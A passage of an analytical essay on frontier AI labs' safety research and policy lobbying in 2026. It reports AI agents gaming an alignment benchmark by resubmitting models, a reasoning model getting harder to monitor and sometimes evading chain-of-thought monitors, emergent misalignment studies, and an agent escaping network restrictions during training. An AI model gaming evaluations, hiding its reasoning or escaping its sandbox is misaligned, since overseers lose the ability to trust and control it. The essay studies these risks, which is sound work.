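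The agents never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy Claude's own behaviour into the small model. The study threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

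A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. For each fault, the study combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the fault on only one test.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents hadn't been working towards. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

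On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The conditions favoured the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to design a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught the agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

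An outside group could have run nearly all of this experiment. The small models were open, Claude Opus 4.8 was available to paying customers, and Anthropic has published the software that ran the agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting chips. Someone had to have built a frontier model, and the researchers needed a customer's access to it.

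One experiment did need more, because it had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The 65% is probably too high, because the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score, whereas in the main experiments that audit was a separate check. Anthropic says the new data is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but outsiders can't check that figure.

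This experiment comes closest to the labs' eventual goal of having one model align its more capable successor. Outsiders don't have unfinished frontier models to practise on. But a developer could give them access to one, so the experiment is better evidence for the access claim than for the employer claim.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's main method for checking its models' alignment also depends on inside access. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. People or other AI systems can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well they can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing and why.

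OpenAI hid this reasoning from users when it released its first reasoning model. Pachocki writes that it did so mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, and partly to stop competitors from copying the model. Both reasons are understandable, but as a result outsiders need OpenAI's permission to study the full text. In this case, the employer claim is partly true because OpenAI restricted access to the reasoning.

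In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could also sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to try. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial", and notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper describing the monitoring of models' written reasoning as valuable but "fragile".

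OpenAI replies that Astra behaved better even though it was harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

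These are good reasons not to panic, but one purpose of monitoring is to check whether a model is as well behaved as it seems. If researchers can see less of a model's reasoning, they should be less confident in its good test results. OpenAI published the finding on the day it began releasing Astra.

Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, some of which OpenAI has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. At least two of these causes come directly from greater capability, so further advances in reasoning models are weakening a safety method that earlier advances made possible.

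Astra's use of "looped Transformers" could weaken it further. These pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

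### A discovery from outside

In 2025, researchers outside the frontier labs used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The team found the same effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, in an open model. The result surprised many people in the field because it meant that a narrow change in training could make a model's behaviour worse across many areas.

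Others have since studied the effect in more detail. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained on narrow material about medicine, finance or sport. Given 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust. Studying a model's internal activity requires its weights, but the model can be an open one well behind the frontier.

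| Result | What the researchers needed | Did they need a frontier employer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents fix faults in small open models | A customer's access to Claude, open models and some chips | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 aligns an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 | A model that only Anthropic had | Yes, unless Anthropic shared it |
| GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor | Astra's full reasoning | Yes, unless OpenAI shared it |
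| METR and Redwood find flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Three weeks of access | No, but they needed OpenAI's permission |
| Narrow training causes broad misalignment | A fine-tuning service or an open model | No |

A few results are enough to reject the claim that important work happens only inside frontier companies, but they can't show where most of it happens. They support the existence and access claims much better than the employer claim.

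The labs have also changed their description of what limits safety research. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in 2023 that it was short of experiments on frontier models. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment was short of human researchers, and that they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A shortage of researchers is a reason to fund them anywhere, not only at frontier labs.

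Anthropic has a good answer to this, based on timing. Bowman's plan assumes that once AI matches human researchers, it will do much of the remaining safety work. The company that builds such a model can use it months before anyone else, and those months may matter a great deal if progress is fast. A frontier employer might therefore soon be worth much more to safety researchers than it was in 2023. But the same model would also speed up the company's capabilities work, so the argument depends on how much the company uses the model for safety and how much for capabilities.

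### The ratio that nobody can calculate

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was important "that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". It didn't say how to calculate this ratio, and nobody has since found a method that the field accepts.

Calculating a ratio requires separating safety from capability, but in the same paragraph OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss them separately. Training models on human feedback, for example, is hard to classify because it made them both less harmful and worth selling. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the safety community often debated whether this "really" was safety research. Counting it as safety would make the early record look much better than counting it as capability.

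Safety also has no natural unit. Suppose a model's rate of refusing dangerous requests rises from 90% to 95%. This is an improvement of about 6% if we measure refusals, but a twofold improvement if we measure failures, which have halved. If capability grew by 50% over the same period, safety fell behind by the first measure and kept ahead by the second. Halving the failure rate also may not make anyone safer. If the new model receives twice as many dangerous requests, the number of failures will stay the same, and each one may do more damage because the model is more capable.

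The most serious problem is that researchers can only count the failures they know how to detect. Chen and colleagues note that some faults are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-run alignment research could look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Much of this research involves judgements that are hard to check, so the measured ratio could rise even if the real one fell.

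People therefore have to rely on proxies:

| Proxy | Recent evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results of alignment tests | Astra had about half as many serious flags as its predecessor | The company chooses the tests, and unknown faults don't appear in them |
| Monitorability | Fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Covers only one way of checking a model |
| Whether a safety method still works on larger models | The agents' fixes worked on models up to 4.7 times as large | Those models were still far from the frontier |
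| Share of computing power spent on safety | OpenAI promised 20% to one team in 2023 | Measures effort, not results |
| Progress on published goals | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy | The company sets its own goals |

The most useful of these may be whether a method keeps working as models improve, because checking it doesn't require measuring overall safety. In 2025, OpenAI said it was looking for methods that become *more* effective as models become more capable. Anyone with access to several generations of models can test this by applying the same method to each. Reading the chain of thought failed this test between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

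People inside the labs doubt that the ratio will rise enough. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a model works for days. Pachocki writes that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence", and he doesn't think any lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Fortune reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September that it doesn't know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned.

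These admissions don't refute the case for research at the frontier. Pachocki argues that the concrete advances in alignment, such as human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, have generally come with advances in AI itself. OpenAI has also said that studying safety empirically can help the world decide whether to slow down. If so, discovering that a safety method is failing counts as a success for the research. But the discovery has to affect what labs do, and the voluntary slowdowns Pachocki hopes for would be a better response than continuing at the same speed.

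### The promise of 20%

In mid-2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured at that point. Outsiders could have measured that promise. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

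According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the promised 20% "never fully materialized". Outsiders can't check this without figures from OpenAI. In 2024 the company replied that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups instead of keeping it in a separate unit. This can be a sensible way to organise research, but it also means outsiders can't track the promised share.

The promise referred only to computing power that OpenAI had already secured in 2023, so the company could have kept it while safety's share of its total computing power fell sharply. If that total had tripled every year, an amount equal to 20% of it in 2023 would have been about 2% two years later and less than 1% after three.

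In August 2026, OpenAI said it was giving priority to safety and alignment work while many other workloads stayed paused after the Hugging Face breach, but it didn't promise safety work a lasting share of its compute.

The Superalignment team's history supports part of the employer claim, since Leike continued his work at Anthropic, another frontier company. He helped with its April 2026 experiment with automated alignment research, an idea the Superalignment team had pursued at OpenAI. But that team lasted less than a year, even though it was inside a frontier lab that had publicly promised it resources.

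## Does leading the market give a lab influence over AI policy?

A lab that learns something alarming from its research can change its own conduct, but it needs a law to change the conduct of other labs. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a big part of Anthropic's theory of change is that leading on AI gets the company into policy discussions in Washington, where it can argue for policies that are adequate to catastrophic risks. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's size would help him influence the direction of the industry.

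### Access, effect and direction

The claim has three parts, and each predicts something different:

- **Access:** officials listen to the company because it leads the market. They should consult it more than they consult smaller companies and outside groups.
- **Effect:** rules change because of the company. A law should contain something that wasn't there before the company asked for it, or should pass when it would otherwise have failed.
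- **Direction:** the change goes beyond the company's own interest. The company should ask for rules that cost it something, make the same requests in private as in public, and keep supporting a bill that becomes stricter.

A company's effect on a law is the hardest thing to show because nobody can see the law that would have passed without the company. Many people help write a bill, and a company that wants to look influential can endorse one that is about to pass anyway. The best evidence of an effect is a change in the bill's text soon after the company asked for it. The direction in which a company pushes policy is easier to judge from its own proposals, although the most informative ones are often private.

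By itself, a lab's access to policymakers is weak evidence of a safety benefit. If that access comes from leading the market, OpenAI, Google and Meta have it too, and may use it to oppose the policies Anthropic wants.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

#### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of models that are very expensive to train to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic asked for in August. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably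 outweighed its drawbacks, without formally endorsing it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, co-sponsored it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The clearest sign of influence in the record is that the bill's text changed after the company's letter, but the changes loosened the bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that rules written in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of creating useless paperwork and missing the real dangers. He may have been right, but a company that simply wanted lighter rules would have asked for much the same amendments.

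#### The ten-year ban on state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have been an extreme case of preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. In June, Amodei called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that a law might be needed because companies' incentives to disclose their safety practices could change as models became more powerful, an argument that also applied to Anthropic.

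The Senate defeated the ban 99 to 1 in July, after what Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as weeks of intense debate. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also opposed the ban. Anthropic's opposition can't have decided a vote with that margin, though it may have helped earlier, when senators were still looking for a compromise. It counts in Anthropic's favor that it opposed the ban while big technology companies were generally pushing for freedom from state rules. But it did not get the federal standard it had asked for, and by October 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a federal AI law.

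#### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. It required large developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines for violations. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred federal rules but said AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". The legislature passed the bill within a week, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

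OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, later said that while lawmakers were debating the bill, OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to subpoena his private messages about it. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Musk, in which Encode had backed Musk, and that it wanted to know who was funding the group.

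Encode was again one of the sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed the bill after most of the work on it was done. The endorsement may still have helped Newsom to sign, because he could point to a frontier company that said it could accept the rules. Nobody outside his office can know how much that mattered.

#### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another safety bill for frontier developers, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said then that the company had no official position, but he worried that the bill was broad enough to affect smaller firms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

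Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic was "helping to pass", along with SB 53 and SB 315, the Illinois audit law. For RAISE, the public record supports only a weaker claim. Two state legislators got the bill through before Anthropic had taken a position, and the governor then made it less demanding. "Helping" might refer to private work.

#### Political spending

A company that leads the market also has money to spend on politics, and so do the people who run it. In August 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started with more than $100 million. The group favoured a single, light set of federal rules over state laws, and it soon chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Brockman gave as an individual, not for OpenAI, and he and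 his wife also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president was funding the opposite side, and the larger fund supported lighter rules. Anthropic's money may have prevented some losses, but the spending on both sides shows a problem with the policy argument for leading the market, because the business that pays for one lab's advocacy also makes its rivals rich.

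#### The White House's attack on Anthropic

In October 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Clark of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported. Anthropic was by then one of the four main American AI companies, and its position had brought it attention but little goodwill from the White House.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government worsened in 2026, when the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how, that June, Anthropic reportedly had half a dozen engineers working inside the National Security Agency while the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic opposed the order, which suggests that being useful to a government doesn't give a company much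 say in what the government does.

#### The White House Accord

Amodei's September 2026 essay asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, help companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and seek coordination with China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that within 72 hours Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto took this as a sign that the slowdown wasn't going to happen.

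Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord 17 days after the essay. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Amodei later wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

The timing suggests his essay had some effect, but the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had already made AI safety front-page news. The accord also does not show that officials listen more to careful companies. Meta and SpaceXAI signed it, although outside graders had ranked both well below Anthropic on safety, and Nvidia signed it mainly as a chipmaker.

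### Anthropic's leaked bill

For most of these episodes, outsiders know only what a company said in public. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is the best available evidence on the direction of influence, because it shows what the company asked for when it didn't expect the public to find out.

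Anthropic had already said publicly what such a law should contain. Its framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with Amodei's June essay, said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework itself. It also set out the aviation-style system Amodei wanted, in which outsiders would test large models for four kinds of risk and the government could block the dangerous ones.

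The natural comparison is with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, with exceptions such as child safety | Much the same, but also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
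| Blocking a model | The government can halt the deployment of dangerous models | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency can suspend a model |
| Rulemaking | Strong powers to write detailed rules later | Almost none. Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or define a safe model |
| Evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |

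*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, which the draft covers elsewhere. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

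#### The critics' case

Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said reading the bill had made him "viscerally angry".

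The draft also reverses the burden of proof in the aviation comparison. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it, but under this bill a developer could release a model unless the government proved that a catastrophe was imminent. The government would have to prove this quickly about a system it didn't build, using information mostly from evaluators the developer had chosen and paid.

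Strengthening the system later would also take another act of Congress, because the draft gives Commerce almost no power to write rules and overrides many state laws. Bores complained that the draft is weaker than Anthropic's own June framework and, in places, than existing state laws, for example on models used inside a company and on deadlines for reporting incidents. He argued that, under the condition Anthropic had published four months earlier, the bill should not have overridden any state law.

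Bores's complaint is the most damaging because he judges the company by a standard it wrote itself, in advance. But he sponsored one of the laws that the draft would largely replace, so he has a stake too.

#### A more favourable reading

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said no other frontier lab had offered as much. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Bullock praised its provisions for giving auditors information and employing them continuously. Hashim also sees the draft's rules on security and on models that escape containment as improvements over FRONTIER.

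Bullock found the draft weaker than FRONTIER mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdown. He pointed out that those two powers would be the easiest to use against a company the president disliked, so even someone who takes safety seriously might limit them if they didn't trust the president. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this, because the government had told agencies to drop the company's products in February and restricted its models in June.

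He still thought a new bill should go further than FRONTIER, because politicians had become much more interested in safety since July. He was also surprised that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for the labs' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That competition would lower standards, even though the bill is Anthropic's own and its founders built their strategy on the idea that competition can raise them.

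#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to become law. He said some of Amodei's September ideas were too new to include. He also said the damage threshold came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider it. According to Cimino, some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation, so a realistic bill had to address preemption.

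Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly on blocking a model in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical dangers, while guarding against abuse of such a large power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wanted the same for AI, so that the government could take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He argued that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and that officials had already forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June without any proper procedure.

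Cimino promised to revise the section on preemption to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut a model down.

Fear of a hostile president explains much of the draft, including the high bar for blocking and the lack of rulemaking. It doesn't explain why the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a dangerous model, since the president doesn't control them. Commercial interest explains that part better, because a company would rather deal with one federal judge than with fifty states. Bargaining could also explain the draft, but companies usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, and FRONTIER already offered more safety regulation than this draft did.

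The draft's direction counts against the claim that Anthropic uses its access mainly for safety, but it doesn't show that the company was insincere in June. The staff who write bills may have given more weight to legal risk than the chief executive does in his essays.

### What the labs proposed on 30 November

Amodei published his next set of proposals 45 days after the leak. His essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of them:

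1. Companies must assess a model's risks before they begin training it, before they use it internally and before they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has licensed, must test models and audit companies. Following a clear procedure, the authorities can stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that poses unacceptable risks.
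3. Independent evaluators must have access close to an employee's.
4. After a large advance in capability, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency in charge can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can block their training or deployment.

Amodei also addressed the main complaint about the October draft. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that companies should remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations.

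This is a large improvement in direction. The fourth principle would limit the AI-assisted research that keeps Anthropic ahead, and the second would let the authorities intervene while a model is still inside the company. But the essay is only an outline, and Anthropic has an example of how much can change before an outline becomes a bill.

Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they would have much force. He thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. Others wanted much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. From the right, Terry's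 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

#### OpenAI's statement

The same day, OpenAI proposed two principles for standards shared by all labs. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing.

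The statement does name a measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always guessed evenly among ten possibilities would score 10, and a better model scores lower. But the score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so someone would have to standardise both. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity.

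OpenAI gives no perplexity score or other number for the cap, and doesn't say who would enforce it. It calls the right level a question that "society must answer". Altman acknowledged that this was "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement in 2023, when Altman and colleagues wrote that the world would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. Three and a half years later, OpenAI has offered a way to measure capability but has not included an authority to inspect systems.

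The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI published in June 2026 and found that it specified preemption far more fully than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess them. OpenAI's *AI policy window* has since urged policymakers to establish "durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. According to the institute, policymakers would have to design most of those safeguards themselves.

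### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal and that regulation mainly serves the industry it covers. In this view, Amodei is seeking protection from competition when he asks for regulation. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can.

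Anthropic's best answer is that its rules would apply only to very large companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Start-ups would be exempt, and a company that can spend $1 billion on research can afford an auditor. SB 53 also targeted developers of highly capable models.

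The leaked bill doesn't fit the usual accusation very well either. A company trying to keep out competitors would want demanding licences and a powerful regulator it could influence, but Anthropic's draft had no licences and a weak regulator. The draft fits another kind of capture better, in which an industry helps write a mild federal law that prevents stricter ones. Safety advocates made that accusation, while Sacks and The Blaze had accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation.

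Stigler's followers should worry most about the proposal in Amodei's September essay for labs to agree on a slower pace. The labs would need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to restrict what they produce. The exemption may be meant for safety, but it would also help the companies that are already ahead. Embedded evaluators and a public record of what the labs agreed would make abuse harder. So would keeping liability, which Amodei insists on even though companies seeking protection from the law usually try to reduce it.

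### Influence without a frontier model

People and groups without a frontier model have shaped AI policy, though they should have achieved little if a company needs to lead the market to influence policy. Encode, which sells no AI, helped sponsor SB 1047 and SB 53. Bores and Gounardes wrote RAISE as state legislators. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks, which California law now requires. In each case, the labs supported, amended or opposed the policy after people without a frontier model had developed it.

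These groups also influenced Anthropic. Within four days of the leak, criticism from Calvin, Bullock, Bores and others led the company to promise new wording on preemption. Hashim thinks it shouldn't have taken public pressure to get that promise.

Unlike Encode, Anthropic builds frontier models, so when it said that it could comply with SB 53, opponents found it harder to claim that the bill would stop companies from building AI. A frontier lab can also tell lawmakers what its unreleased models can do. Amodei thinks Mythos proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become a matter of national strategy, and only a company that had built such a model could have shown that.

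A lab doesn't have to be the market leader to do either of these things, though. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in revenue when it endorsed SB 53, and a smaller company that had built a strong model could have given the same evidence. The record suggests that a frontier lab's support helps people who already have a bill, but it is much weaker evidence that safety legislation depends on a careful company leading the market.

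### What the next Congress could show

A new Congress sits from January 2027, and any bill the old one hasn't passed will have to start again. Both companies can then choose publicly which bills to support. FRONTIER's sponsors can reintroduce their bill, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another. Bullock also expects more ambitious bills that would place auditors inside the labs.

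By the end of 2027, four observations would help to test the labs' claims about policy:

| What to look for | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised bill | The text lets states go further and lets officials set standards for evaluators | The text still stops states from suspending a model, or Anthropic never publishes one |
| A bill stricter than FRONTIER | Anthropic backs it publicly, including powers that could be used against the company | Anthropic stays silent or asks for weaker powers |
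| The 60 to 90 day wait | A bill with a chance of passing includes a similar rule | No such bill takes it up |
| OpenAI's limit on superintelligence | OpenAI names a number and a body to enforce it | OpenAI supports preemption but adds neither |

The waiting period is particularly useful for testing Anthropic's influence. Many people have called for audits, so a law requiring them would be weak evidence of who persuaded Congress. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor is a much more distinctive proposal, and if it became law, Anthropic could reasonably claim some of the credit.

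Private lobbying will be harder to follow. American companies have to report every quarter which bills they lobbied on, but not whether they wanted to strengthen or weaken them. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their lobbying easier to follow by publishing the drafts and amendments they send to Congress.

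## If one lab slows down, do the others carry on?

The law that Amodei outlined in November and the standards that OpenAI proposed the same day would apply to every frontier developer. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, more careful companies are at a competitive disadvantage. That argument is part of the premise, behind most of the labs' reasons, that the technology would arrive anyway.

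The broad version of the premise is that the world would have roughly the AI it has now, at roughly the same time, if OpenAI or Anthropic had never existed. No observation can settle that. The narrow version is that when one company slows down, its rivals don't, and it loses ground to them. Companies have slowed down several times since 2022, which provides some evidence about the narrow version. That version would be wrong if rivals slowed down too, or if the slower company lost little ground.

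### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

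This is the best single case for the small form of the prediction. Anthropic held back a chatbot and a rival released a similar product, so chatbots reached the public perhaps three months later than they otherwise would have. Anthropic also lost the chance to introduce the public to chatbots.

But Amodei and the rival's other founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier, after leading the work on the language models that ChatGPT was developed from. The case shows that two teams with the same methods and many of the same ideas could build the same thing at about the same time. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company without that history would have done so.

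### The pauses of 2026

#### OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then gradually allowed this again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring raised the computing power needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%.

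When OpenAI announced all this on 18 August, it had already resumed the paused training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure and didn't say how long the pause lasted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI announced the pause.

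#### Anthropic

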